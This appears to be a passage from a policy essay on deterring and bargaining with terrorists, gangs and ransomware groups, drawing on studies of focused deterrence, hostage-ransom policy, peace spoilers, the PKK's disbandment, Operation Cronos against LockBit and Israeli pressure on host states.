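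A threat can't deter an offender who doesn't know about it. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite a Californian study from 1968 in which 62 per cent of prisoners knew the maximum penalties for various serious crimes, compared with 25 per cent of other people. Many of the people a new law was meant to deter would have learned the penalty only after their arrest.

### Threatening the whole gang

In the 1990s, under Operation Ceasefire, the authorities in Boston warned gang members directly that shootings would bring a concentrated police response against the whole gang, not just the person who fired. They also offered help to members who wanted to leave. Criminologists call this approach focused deterrence. It relies on making the response to one kind of crime quicker, more likely and better known, so it does not need longer sentences.

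Punishing the whole group relies on some members being more patient than others. A nineteen-year-old with a grudge may not care about the consequences of a shooting, but older members with an income to protect probably do, and they have ways to stop him. A study of illegal gun markets in Chicago found that gangs that worried about the police response to gun violence kept guns away from their younger, more impulsive members. A gang member who would shoot first because he expects his rivals to shoot him also has less reason to do so if he knows they have been warned of the same punishment.

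*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) combined 24 evaluations of such programmes, 23 of them American. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, where a larger number means a larger fall in crime relative to the comparison group.

| Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.383 |
| Aimed at gangs and other criminal groups | 0.657 |
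| Aimed at high-risk individuals | 0.204 |
| Aimed at open-air drug markets | 0.091 |
| Weaker designs, with dissimilar comparison groups | 0.703 |
| Stronger designs, with matched comparison groups | 0.194 |
| All, after an adjustment for unpublished results | 0.215 |

None of the 24 programmes had been tested in a randomised trial, and the estimated effects were much larger in studies with weaker designs. In Boston, for example, youth homicides fell by 63 per cent after the first Ceasefire programme, but the evaluation compared Boston with other cities, and homicide rates change for many reasons. When the city revived the programme in the 2000s, researchers compared the targeted gangs with similar gangs elsewhere in Boston and found 31 per cent fewer shootings.

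Weak study designs probably don't fully explain why the measured effect is larger for gangs. Nine of the twelve gang evaluations used dissimilar comparison groups, which could have exaggerated the effect. But the other three, in Los Angeles, Chicago and Boston, still found effects of 0.41 to 0.57, well above the averages for individuals and drug markets.

*Focused deterrence can reduce crime* (Braga, Turchan and Weisburd, 2026) has since provided better evidence by reviewing 50 evaluations, including nine randomised trials. Relative to the comparison groups, crime fell by 23 per cent overall and by 16 per cent in the randomised trials. This is reasonably strong evidence that the approach works, but it does not separate the effect of the threat from the effects of offering help and involving local people. Agencies also often struggle to keep the programmes going. In Kansas City, homicides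 were down 40 per cent after one month and 29 per cent after six months, but there was no statistically significant reduction after a year.

The threat can also influence gangs that the police have not singled out. In Boston, shootings involving the rivals and allies of targeted gangs fell by 24 per cent relative to shootings involving similar gangs. This makes it more plausible that Trager and Zagorcheva's proposal, to concentrate on whichever terrorist group proves most dangerous, could work. But street gangs are much easier to watch and punish than most terrorist groups. The police know many gang members by name, can find them within days, and can often arrest them for other offences, but they could do very little of this to a terrorist cell they had not discovered.

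The offers of help also need to bring benefits quickly. At a yearly discount factor of 0.7, a benefit that arrives in five years is worth about 17 per cent as much as the same benefit today. Job training that eventually leads to a good wage may therefore appeal less to an impatient gang member than somewhere to live this month.

### Acting early in a plot

Impatience strengthens Trager and Zagorcheva's case for punishing early preparations, because at the start of a long plot the reward is distant as well as unlikely. Suppose again that an attacker values success at 100 and punishment at −200, and that any punishment would begin two years after he decides to go ahead. The table shows how likely punishment must be to stop him from joining a four-year plot with a 5% chance of success, and to stop him from carrying out an imminent attack with a 50% chance.

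| Decision | Perfectly patient attacker | Attacker with a discount factor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a four-year plot | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Carrying out the attack | 25% | 51% |

The impatient man is easier to deter than the patient one when he joins, but much harder to deter just before the attack. If punishment began at once, the risk needed to stop him would fall to about 0.6 per cent when he joins and 25 per cent just before the attack.

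Many impatient people would never join a four-year plot, even without a threat. Those who do join may be more patient than the average offender, or may enjoy being part of the group while they prepare. If they join for the companionship, they get it from the first day, so the long wait before the attack no longer helps the government deter them. Impatient people are also more dangerous when an attack needs little preparation, because there is then hardly any early stage at which to deter them.

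### Suicidal attackers and single catastrophes

A man who expects to die in his attack has no reason to care how likely or how prompt punishment would be afterwards. But he may care about being arrested beforehand, since that would prevent the attack. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that some people who would give their lives for certain success would not begin a plan that might achieve nothing. The risk of early detection could therefore deter some people who are not afraid of prison itself.

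Denial can influence him too, even if he has very little patience, because he would feel the disappointment of a failed attack as soon as he would have enjoyed a success. Al-Qaeda's bombers chose the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than the better protected buildings in the Middle East. Critics of defensive measures saw this as proof that protecting one place only moves the attack to another. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that attackers who must settle for less valuable targets gain less from terrorism, and so have less reason to attempt it.

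The methods that work on street crime depend on repetition, which makes them hard to apply to catastrophic attacks. Gangs learn that the police are serious when they see what happens to the first gang that ignores a warning. A government that wants to deter a single attack on a whole city has no earlier cases to point to, and it could make an example of the first attacker only after the catastrophe. A potential attacker therefore has to guess his chance of being caught, and he may guess too low.

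The standard of success also differs. A programme that reduces shootings by 16 per cent saves lives every year and is probably worth its cost. Reducing the risk of an attack that could kill a million people by the same proportion would also be valuable, but 84 per cent of the risk would remain. And the restraint formula implies that even a patient person would attack if they valued a single success highly enough.

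The steps that lead up to a catastrophic attack may still be common enough for ordinary policing. Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen, for example, may need to buy controlled materials that others will have tried to buy illegally before. Authorities could build a reputation for catching such buyers quickly, even if nobody had ever attempted the attack itself. This would work best against plots that require many such purchases, and least well against an attacker who already had the materials.

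## Can a government strike a bargain that such an actor will keep?

A government may be able to bargain with an attacker who hardly thinks about prison, or a group that no army can destroy, by offering money or part of what they want. Governments that could not stop such actors with threats have therefore paid ransoms, released prisoners or granted autonomy. These bargains depend on promises because one side usually has to act before it can be sure that the other will.

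### Why deals fail that both sides want

Suppose a government and an armed group each value a settlement at 60 and continued fighting at 40, and a side gets nothing if it keeps the agreement while the other breaks it. Each side gains by signing only if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one in three. If either side puts the chance at 40 per cent, it will refuse to sign, and this commitment problem keeps the war going even though both would be better off ending it.

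The government may suspect that the group is only playing for time, or that its leaders mean what they say but cannot bring their followers with them. Duyvesteyn and Schuurman (2011) warn that groups do use talks to recover before their next offensive, and that talks can split a group and leave hardliners who are more violent than before. The group worries that once it has disarmed and come out of hiding, the police will know where its members live and the government will have lost its main reason to honour the deal. If a new minister cancelled an amnesty, which could be done in a day, the group might need years to rebuild.

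Barbara Walter's *Committing to Peace* (2002) examined civil war negotiations between 1940 and 1992. The two sides signed a bargain in 62 per cent of them, but almost half of these treaties never took effect, so only about a third of negotiations led to a settlement that was carried out. Resolving the original dispute was evidently not enough to make a bargain hold. Andrew Mack reports that violence resumed after 32 per cent of the peace agreements reached between 1950 and 2004, and that ceasefires fail more often. Duyvesteyn and Schuurman suggest that military victory may bring a more stable peace, but that is little help to a government that has fought for twenty years without winning.

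Some agreements reduce the risk of betrayal. Kydd and Walter recommend outside monitors, who can tell each side whether the other is complying, and outside enforcers, who can punish cheating. A settlement can also give the weaker side some protection, such as a guaranteed share of power. A government that joins the European Union puts its membership at risk if it later mistreats a minority. These remedies suit a group with territory and known leaders much better than a hidden cell, whose disarmament nobody could verify.

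### A vow never to pay

A hostage deal is a much smaller bargain than a peace treaty, and it can be over in an afternoon. Many governments nevertheless promise never to make one, in the hope that nobody will take hostages for a ransom that will not come. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to work out when a government would want to tie its hands in this way. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe how the game unfolds:

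1. The government decides how much to spend on protection, which determines the chance that a kidnapping will fail.
2. The group decides whether to attempt one.
3. If the group captures a hostage, the government either gives in or refuses.

Let f be the chance that the attempt fails and L the group's loss if it does. Let v be the chance, in the group's view, that the government will give in. The group gains M if it gets its demands and N if it gets only publicity or martyrdom. A kidnapping then looks worthwhile when

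(1 − f) × [v × M + (1 − v) × N] > f × L

Suppose that M is 100, L is 40 and half of all attempts fail. If the group wants only the ransom, N is 0, and it will attempt a kidnapping if it thinks the chance of payment is above 40 per cent. A vow that brings this chance close to zero would deter it. But if publicity alone is worth 50, the group expects to gain 25 from success and lose 20 from failure, so it will attempt a kidnapping even when it is certain that the government will refuse. The vow still helps a little, because with it the government could deter the group by making 56 per cent of attempts fail, whereas a government that always paid would have to stop 72 per cent.

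The vow must also survive an actual kidnapping. Let X be the harm the government suffers if it refuses and loses the hostage, K the cost of the concession, and R the cost of the later kidnappings that giving in would encourage. The government will refuse only if

X < K + R

With K at 20 and R at 50, the government will refuse to pay for any hostage it values at less than 70. It may have made its vow sincerely, with ordinary hostages in mind, and then face a kidnapper holding a bus full of children. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the choice that was best beforehand is no longer best when the government has to act. Kidnappers can also choose their victims, so even if only one potential hostage in a hundred is worth more than 70, a group that knows which one can ignore the vow.

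R depends on how much the decision-maker cares about the future. If giving in would lead to further kidnappings costing 3.2 a year, starting next year, the present value of that cost is about 50 at the government's discount factor of 0.94 from the earlier example, but only about 8 at the president's 0.71. The president would therefore pay for any hostage worth more than 28, and his successor would have to deal with the kidnappings that followed.

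According to Sandler and Arce, a government's vow never to concede to hostage-takers is fully effective only if the group believes it, the government knows in advance how much it will lose by refusing, the group gains nothing except from concessions, and protection is good enough to prevent successful kidnappings. They doubt any of these conditions holds in practice. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for schoolchildren captured at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran in 1985 and 1986 to free Americans in Lebanon. A constitutional ban on concessions or a heavy penalty for making them would make a vow more believable, but it would also force the government to let some hostages die when it would rather save them.

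### Kidnappings in West Germany

West Germany met kidnappers' demands at first but later refused them. In February 1975 a militant group called the 2 June Movement kidnapped Peter Lorenz, a candidate for mayor of West Berlin. The government freed five prisoners and flew them to South Yemen, and the kidnappers released Lorenz unharmed. Both sides kept the bargain, but some of the prisoners went back to terrorism.

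Within two months, the Red Army Faction seized the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded the release of 26 prisoners. This time the government refused, and the attackers killed two diplomats. In September 1977 the group tried again. It kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' federation, killing his driver and three police officers, and demanded the release of 11 prisoners, including its founders. Palestinian allies then hijacked a Lufthansa airliner to add pressure. German commandos stormed the plane in Mogadishu and rescued the passengers. Three of the imprisoned leaders were then found dead in their cells, and the kidnappers murdered Schleyer.

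Payne and colleagues credit these refusals with ending the group's kidnappings for prisoners. The sequence fits the hostage game well. The Lorenz exchange raised v, and the government needed two refusals, both of which led to deaths, to lower it again. Schleyer was about as valuable a hostage as the group could have found outside the government. But the group continued to assassinate officials and businessmen until the early 1990s, and the refusals may have made killing more attractive relative to kidnapping.

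### Do ransoms cause kidnappings?

*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the American policy of making no concessions to hostage-takers to President Nixon's answer to a single demand. In March 1973, Palestinian gunmen holding diplomats in Khartoum demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian.

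Jenkins says the policy might not deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. Many have reason not to care, because a family, an employer or another government may pay instead. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the 1970s, guerrillas turned to companies for ransom, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about thirty bank robberies to raise $1 million, which their Argentine counterparts could get from a single kidnapping.

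In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) make the best statistical case for refusing. They followed the rate of kidnappings over time for three groups of countries that differed in how often kidnappers won concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the longer period from 1978.

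New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) seems to contradict this. Its database of 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001 shows no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most hostages, with 225, and Britain, which also refuses, had 137. Italy and France, which reportedly pay, had 148 and 143. The countries differed most clearly in how many of their hostages went free. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81 per cent of those from European Union countries other than Britain were freed, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans.

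Brandt and colleagues asked whether a group of countries suffered more kidnappings than it otherwise would have, while New America compared countries' totals. A country's total depends heavily on how many of its citizens are within kidnappers' reach. Suppose a country that refuses to pay has 20,000 citizens in dangerous regions and one in a thousand is kidnapped each year, while a country that pays has 10,000 there and two in a thousand are kidnapped. Each country has 20 people taken hostage a year, although citizens of the paying country face twice the risk.

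Ransoms may also endanger people from every country. Jenkins cites a West Point study which found that jihadists often kidnapped whoever was available, and that nationality mattered mainly after the capture. If a French ransom pays for more kidnappers, and they cannot tell a French aid worker from an American one until they have her passport, kidnappings of both will rise. A comparison between countries would not show this effect, though a study over time might.

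The estimate by Brandt and colleagues is not conclusive either. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. The countries' conduct also differed less than their reputations. Between 1978 and 2000, kidnappers won concessions from someone in 23.1 per cent of cases involving Americans, compared with 20.2 per cent for the countries known for paying. The American figure fell to 10.7 per cent in 2001–2013. Ransoms probably encourage kidnapping, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and there is little evidence that a vow not to pay protects a country's own citizens.

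The data also show that some very violent groups keep this kind of bargain. The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that ruled parts of Syria and Iraq, released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the other died in captivity. A kidnapper who kills hostages after being paid will find it harder to collect a ransom for the next one, so even a group that publishes films of beheadings has a reason to honour a ransom deal.

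A government can refuse to pay, or tolerate payment and then pursue the kidnappers. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, yet the crime is rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Jenkins concludes that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. Research on ordinary crime similarly finds that certainty of punishment matters most for deterrence, but police can rarely make punishment certain in a war zone.

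### Extremists who attack to wreck a deal

A peace settlement has to hold for years, even though some people on the side that signs it oppose it. Those who use violence to prevent or destroy a settlement are known as spoilers. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) models how they exploit mistrust. After a bombing, the government cannot tell whether the other side's moderate leader was unable to stop it or chose not to. The attack looks like a betrayal if the government thinks he is strong, but reveals little about his intentions if it thinks he is weak. Spoilers are therefore most likely to succeed when the moderates seem strong.

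This helps explain why Hamas's bombings did so much damage to the Oslo peace process after Yasser Arafat's election victory in 1996. The victory made Arafat seem able to control Palestinian violence, so when the attacks came, many Israelis concluded that he was unwilling to stop them. A government wants a negotiating partner strong enough to deliver peace, but it also blames a strong partner more for each attack that partner fails to prevent.

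The evidence that small groups can have this effect goes beyond Oslo. A study by the political scientists Michael Findley and Joseph Young found that terrorism by fringe groups during civil wars can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull often lead to a new war (summarised in American University, 2016).

### Why concessions can leave a more violent group

Violence sometimes rises after a deal. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people from 1978 to 1980. In *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, Bueno de Mesquita (2005) explains this with a model of a group made up of moderates and extremists. The government's offer satisfies the moderates, who leave, and the extremists take over what remains.

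A settlement that only the moderates accept can increase violence, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a movement has 100 units of resources. Moderates want to spend 20 per cent on attacks and extremists want to spend 60 per cent. If they have equal influence, they spend 40 units. If the moderates leave and the extremists keep everything, spending on attacks rises to 60. If the extremists keep only half, because donors stop giving or the moderates take their share, it falls to 30. In this example, the settlement reduces violence only if the extremists lose more than a third of the movement's resources.

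A government could try to satisfy the extremists too. Sandler and Arce point out that the government often does not know how many extremists there are, and that moderates have a reason to pose as extremists to get a better offer. If the government thinks there are few extremists, it will make the smaller offer and accept the risk that they fight on. Foreign sponsors who subsidise the violence make this outcome more likely.

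In Bueno de Mesquita's model, a government makes concessions that might increase violence because former members know where their old comrades hide and how they operate. The Provisional IRA, for example, helped to suppress the Real IRA, a splinter group that bombed the town of Omagh four months after the Good Friday peace agreement of 1998. Such help also gives the moderates leverage over the government, because they can stop helping if it breaks its promises.

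The players in this model are perfectly patient, and discount the future only because the conflict may end. Suppose the moderates lose a fifth as much by helping the government as they gain from its concessions. They will keep helping as long as the chance of the conflict ending in any one period is below 80 per cent. The government must also expect enough benefit from their help to justify the concessions. If it is about to win, it has little reason to keep making them, and the moderates have little reason to trust it.

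In the model, the government cannot make peace with every faction. Once the last extremists have signed, the government no longer needs the moderates' help, so nothing forces it to honour its concessions. The factions foresee this, so one of them keeps fighting. This result depends on leaving out voters, courts and foreign governments, any of which might punish a government for breaking its promises. The model also does not prove that concessions caused ETA's violence, since Spain was going through a turbulent transition from dictatorship to democracy in the same years.

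### How groups end

Terrorist groups that have ended often did so through negotiation. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) covers 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. By 2006, 268 of them had ended, and the other 380 were still active or had splintered into new groups.

| How the 268 groups ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Joined the political process | 43% |
| Police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
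| Achieved victory | 10% |
| Military force | 7% |

*How Terrorist Groups End* (RAND, 2008) found that groups with narrow goals were more likely to end through politics. This fits the condition that the two sides' preferences must overlap. A government can offer a province more autonomy, but it has nothing comparable to offer a group that wants to abolish the state.

Audrey Cronin's *How Terrorism Ends* (2009) makes negotiation look much rarer. Only about 18 per cent of the 457 groups Cronin examined had negotiated over their main aims. Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. In Jones and Libicki's data, the groups that ended through politics were 43 per cent of those that had ended, but only about 18 per cent of all 648. Cronin also found that talks usually dragged on while some violence continued, rather than quickly ending the violence or collapsing.

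Neither figure gives the chance that a new offer will succeed, because governments tend to negotiate with groups that have lasted for years and have leaders worth talking to. The figures do show that deals with armed groups are possible and not extremely rare.

### The Kurdistan Workers' Party

The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) began fighting the Turkish state in 1984, and the conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. An earlier attempt at peace collapsed in 2015. The group's founder, Abdullah Öcalan, has been in a Turkish prison since 1999, but most of its members still treat him as their leader.

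In October 2024 Devlet Bahçeli, a nationalist ally of President Erdoğan, suggested that Öcalan might qualify for release if he disbanded the PKK. The next day, attackers killed five people at an aerospace company near Ankara. The PKK said that one of its units had planned the attack long before and that it had nothing to do with the offer. The talks continued. In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to dissolve itself. The group declared a ceasefire on 1 March and announced on 12 May that it would disband and end its armed struggle.

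Each side then waited for the other. In July, thirty fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq, and in October the PKK said it was withdrawing its remaining forces from Turkey. The Turkish parliament set up a commission in August, and some of its members visited Öcalan in prison in November. Soon afterwards, a PKK commander said the group would do nothing more until Turkey freed Öcalan and recognised Kurdish rights in the constitution. In February 2026 the commission approved a report that recommended new laws on the fighters' return, but made them conditional on official confirmation that the group had disarmed. At that point, the PKK had destroyed few weapons in public, and parliament had not yet passed the laws.

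Öcalan's authority has made the process easier than most. No large faction had openly broken away by early 2026, so the government did not face the usual remnant of extremists. The order of steps is harder to settle, because fighters who disarm before the law changes could face prosecution, but they could keep their rifles if the law changes first. Turkey may have other reasons to keep its word, since Erdoğan could benefit from Kurdish votes in parliament and the PKK's allies in Syria had their own forces. If Bueno de Mesquita's model is right, the process will be most fragile once the group has given up its last means of pressure.

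### Extortionists with a reputation to protect

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files and sell it the key. Most also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. The victim usually does not know who the gang's members are, and cannot sue if the gang takes the money and sends nothing. Victims have nevertheless paid hundreds of millions of dollars a year, largely because gangs have a record of supplying keys that work.

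LockBit, for several years the most active of these gangs, ran its business on this basis. It rented its software and website to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept about 80 per cent of the ransom. Unlike some rival gangs, which collected the money and then paid their affiliates, LockBit let affiliates collect it and pass on its share, so they did not have to trust LockBit to pay them. When an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, LockBit protected its valuable brand by giving up the ransom. It apologised, said it had expelled the affiliate for breaking its rules, and gave the hospital a free decryption key.

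In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries took over LockBit's systems in an operation called Cronos. They used the gang's website to attack its reputation instead of simply switching it off. Affiliates who logged in found a message telling them that the police had their details. The police also announced finding data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it. In May they named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the gang's leader, and the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky for victims to pay.

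LockBit put up a new website within a week, but it did not recover its position. By May 2024 the National Crime Agency counted 69 active affiliates, down from 194, and reported that average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. In May 2025 an unknown hacker broke into the gang's systems and published thousands of its messages with victims. That September LockBit released a new version of its software, which researchers soon linked to attacks. The operation badly damaged the business but did not end it, partly because Khoroshev remained out of reach in Russia.

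Victims pay for a decryption key and for a promise to delete stolen files. A company can test the key the same day, so a gang that sells bad keys will soon lose customers. But nobody can verify that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file, and the promise to do so has to last forever. LockBit supplied working keys but broke its promise to delete files. A government that bargains with any hidden group for restraint should expect the same pattern, and should reward only behavior it can observe.

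Police pressure can also make gangs less honest. The FBI disrupted a rival gang, BlackCat, in December 2023. A few months later, Change Healthcare paid a ransom of $22 million. The affiliate who had carried out the attack complained that BlackCat had kept all of it, and BlackCat put up a fake police notice and shut down. The affiliate said he still had the stolen data, and another gang later demanded a second ransom for it. BlackCat may have cheated because the FBI had left it less time to operate, much as the Congolese militia turned from taxing to looting. Or $22 million may have been enough to tempt it anyway.

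Less trustworthy gangs are worse for victims who have already paid, but they give the next victim a reason to refuse to pay. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Better backups and other police operations probably contributed, and many affiliates moved to other gangs. Still, destroying trust between criminals and their customers seems useful when the criminals cannot be arrested.

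### An attacker who asks for nothing

Police negotiators look for certain conditions before they expect talks with a hostage-taker to succeed. Dolnik (2003) lists several, including that the hostage-taker wants to live, that he makes demands, and that the negotiator has time to win his trust. A lone attacker who intends to kill as many people as he can and then die meets none of these conditions. He makes no demands that a concession could satisfy, and the attack may be nearly over by the time the police arrive.

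Any offer therefore has to come earlier and address whatever is driving him rather than a demand. Most lone attackers give away their intentions months ahead and keep some social ties, so there is often time to make an offer. It might be psychiatric treatment, somewhere to live, help with a dispute at work, or the company of people who do not encourage him to attack. If Abrahms is right that many people join armed groups for friendship, some of those who act alone might respond to friendship too. As with gang members, the benefit would have to come quickly.

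He would also need to believe that accepting help would not immediately get him jailed. Police cannot honestly promise this to someone who has already built a bomb, but they may be able to promise it to someone who has only talked about one. The same assurance matters to his family and friends, who are more likely than the police to hear him talk about it. His mother has more reason to call for help if she expects him to see a doctor than if she expects him to get a twenty-year sentence. The government is then bargaining with her, and she probably cares a great deal about her son's future even if he does not.

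## Can weak and failed states be held responsible for armed groups on their soil?

A host state, the country from whose territory an armed group operates, can sometimes restrain the group, as a mother might restrain a lone attacker. A government that cannot find or frighten the group can therefore threaten the host and leave it to deal with the group. The host has a capital that can be bombed and trade that can be blockaded. It will also probably still exist in ten years, so it has reason to care about future losses even if the group does not.

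Hosts can respond to rewards as well as threats. In the late fourteenth century, Japanese pirates raided the Chinese coast, and the Ming emperors could not catch them. As Nakao (2016) recounts in *Transnational Policing*, China offered Japan's rulers, the Muromachi shogunate, very profitable trade and asked them to suppress the pirates. The shogunate arrested and handed over some pirate chiefs, and piracy fell substantially soon after the trade began. It surged again in the sixteenth century, after the shogunate had lost control of much of Japan, although many of the later pirates were Chinese.

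### Hosts that will not act and hosts that cannot

Some hosts tolerate a group because they like what it does, and others because they lack the police, soldiers or authority to stop it. Let e be the chance that the host would stop the attacks if it tried, and H the cost of trying, including casualties, public anger and the loss of a useful ally. As before, C is the harm threatened, and q is the chance of suffering it if the attacks continue. A host that tries pays H and escapes punishment only if it succeeds, so trying is worthwhile when

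e × q × C > H

A strong host might have an e of 0.8 and an H of 20. It would act if it expected to lose more than 25 by doing nothing. A weak host, facing a group that could fight back, might have an e of 0.1 and an H of 40. It would act only if it expected to lose more than 400, and even then the attacks would probably continue. Bombing the weak host's roads and barracks could make matters worse by lowering e.

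The victim could instead promise to spare any host that makes an honest effort, whatever the result. The weak host would then act if it expected to lose more than 40. But the victim would have to tell an honest effort from a pretence. In Nakao's model, a host is often better placed than the victim to identify, threaten and attack the group, but the victim may not know what the host has done or how much it would have to give up to do more.

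### Israel's pressure on its neighbours

*Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) studied Israel's use of this kind of pressure against every state on its borders since 1949. It argues that pressure to control an armed group works better against stronger host states, although threats between states are usually thought to work better against weaker opponents. The host's regime must be cohesive enough to put national security ahead of internal rivalries, and it needs institutions that can impose its decisions on the group.

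| Host | Condition of the regime | Result of Israeli pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, early 1950s | The king, and then the officers who overthrew him, wanted to stop raids into Israel but could not police Gaza | Raids continued |
| Egypt, after 1956 | Nasser had gained authority from the Suez War and from reforms at home | Egypt prevented attacks from its territory |
| Syria, 1960s | Rival factions of the ruling Baath Party competed to support Palestinian groups | Attacks increased |
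| Syria, 1970s | Hafez al-Assad led a stable regime | Threats worked |
| Lebanon, 1990s and 2006 | The government was much weaker than Hezbollah | Pressure failed |

Egypt is a useful comparison because its weak governments also wanted the raids to stop, so a new desire to stop them cannot by itself explain the improvement after 1956. But Israel had also just shown in the Suez War how much harm it could do, and from 1957 United Nations peacekeepers patrolled the Egyptian side of the border. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much of the improvement was due to Nasser's stronger position.

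Weakness made the Syrian regime more generous to armed groups. Pearlman (2019) explains that competing Baath leaders gave Palestinian fighters unprecedented support and freedom, and that Israeli strikes could not overcome the divisions that had caused this. Assad ended those divisions, and Atzili writes in *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah* that Israeli threats against him then had the intended effect. But a regime strong enough to comply with a threat can also choose not to. Payne and colleagues report that Syria felt little need to restrain the Palestinian groups it harboured, because it knew that Israel feared a wider war. Both accounts could be true if Assad kept his own border quiet while helping groups that attacked from elsewhere.

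Israel's operations in Lebanon in 1993 and 1996 were meant to pressure the Lebanese government into restraining Hezbollah. The plan was for shelling and air strikes to drive villagers north towards Beirut, where they would become a burden on the government. Israel also bombed bridges and power stations. But the government was too weak to restrain Hezbollah, and Syria, which had tens of thousands of soldiers in Lebanon, had more influence over the group. Payne and colleagues judge that neither operation achieved its aim. Reports of civilian deaths led Israeli leaders to promise not to strike civilian areas, and Hezbollah kept operating from those areas.

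*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) also treats Israel's pressure on Lebanon in the 1990s as a failure. It contrasts this with 1973, when the Soviet Union forced the United States to put pressure on Israel. The United States supplied Israel with weapons, which gave it leverage over Israel that the Lebanese government never had over Hezbollah.

Israel's commanders tried again in the 2006 war. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages until its government took responsibility for Hezbollah. When a minister asked whether the government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly replied that this was not his business. Pearlman and Atzili think that Israeli commanders had come to value shows of force for their own sake, and that many Israelis believed Lebanon ought to control its border, whether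 or not it could.

In August 2025, after Israel had greatly weakened Hezbollah, a new Lebanese government told its army to draw up a plan for disarming the group. Weakening Hezbollah seems to have done more to make Lebanon act than bombing its power stations had.

A host government is easier to pressure when it has its own reasons to act. The Mexican government pursued Pancho Villa after 1916 partly to get American troops to leave and partly because Villa was its enemy. France had a capable police force throughout the years when the Basque group ETA took refuge there. But according to Payne and colleagues, Spain could fight ETA effectively only after France agreed to close those refuges and hand over captured leaders.

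### The Soviet hostages in Beirut

On 30 September 1985, gunmen in Beirut kidnapped four Soviet embassy staff. They killed one within days but freed the others a month later, while some American hostages in Lebanon remained captive for years. The kidnappers said they had released the men "to show our good will", according to *Russian envoys freed* (1985), a Reuters report in The Press. Another explanation soon spread, that the KGB had kidnapped a militant leader's relative and sent back parts of his body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Alpha Males in Beirut* (2024) concludes that this story was largely fabricated.

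Payne and colleagues think that a threat to Iran, Hezbollah's patron, may have secured the release of the kidnapped Soviet diplomats. Yury Perfiliev, the head of the KGB's Beirut station, later said that he had gone to see Muhammad Hussein Fadlallah, a cleric associated with Hezbollah. According to RFE/RL's *Kidnapping Of Soviet Diplomats*, Perfiliev warned him that a Soviet nuclear missile might accidentally land on Qom, the Iranian city where he said Ayatollah Khomeini lived.

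But a CIA assessment of 15 October 1985, preserved in the Reagan Library's *Terrorism* (1985) file, identified the kidnappers as members of a Sunni group, not Hezbollah. Syria was attacking the group's allies in the northern city of Tripoli, and the kidnappers' main demand was that Syrian forces withdraw from the area. The Soviet Union pressured Syria, a ceasefire in Tripoli followed on 3 October, and Syrian officials warned Lebanese Islamist leaders that the Soviets would retaliate. American analysts saw no unusual Soviet military activity.

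The kidnappers held the men for almost four weeks after the ceasefire, so that concession alone probably did not secure their release. We cannot tell how much the missile threat added, because the main witness is the man who says he made it. It is better documented that Moscow asked Syria and Iran, which both had influence in Lebanon, to put pressure on the kidnappers.

### Could a state secretly give terrorists a nuclear weapon?

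A sponsor that expected to stay anonymous after an attack might give a group a weapon. *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press, 2013) assessed this risk by looking at how often investigators had traced conventional terrorist attacks to the groups responsible.

| Type of attack | Share traced to a group |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths | 40% |
| 100 or more deaths | 73% |
| 10 or more deaths, on the territory of the United States or a major ally | 97% (36 of 37) |

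Their argument then moves from the group to its sponsor:

1. A leader who gave away a nuclear weapon would be trusting the group with his country's survival. He would therefore choose a competent group with which he had a long relationship.
2. Few established groups have state sponsors, and those that do usually have only one. Identifying the group would leave investigators with very few suspects.
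3. In 2013, only one country that sponsored terrorism, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.
4. A leader who fears retaliation too much to use the weapon himself would therefore also be afraid to give it to terrorists.

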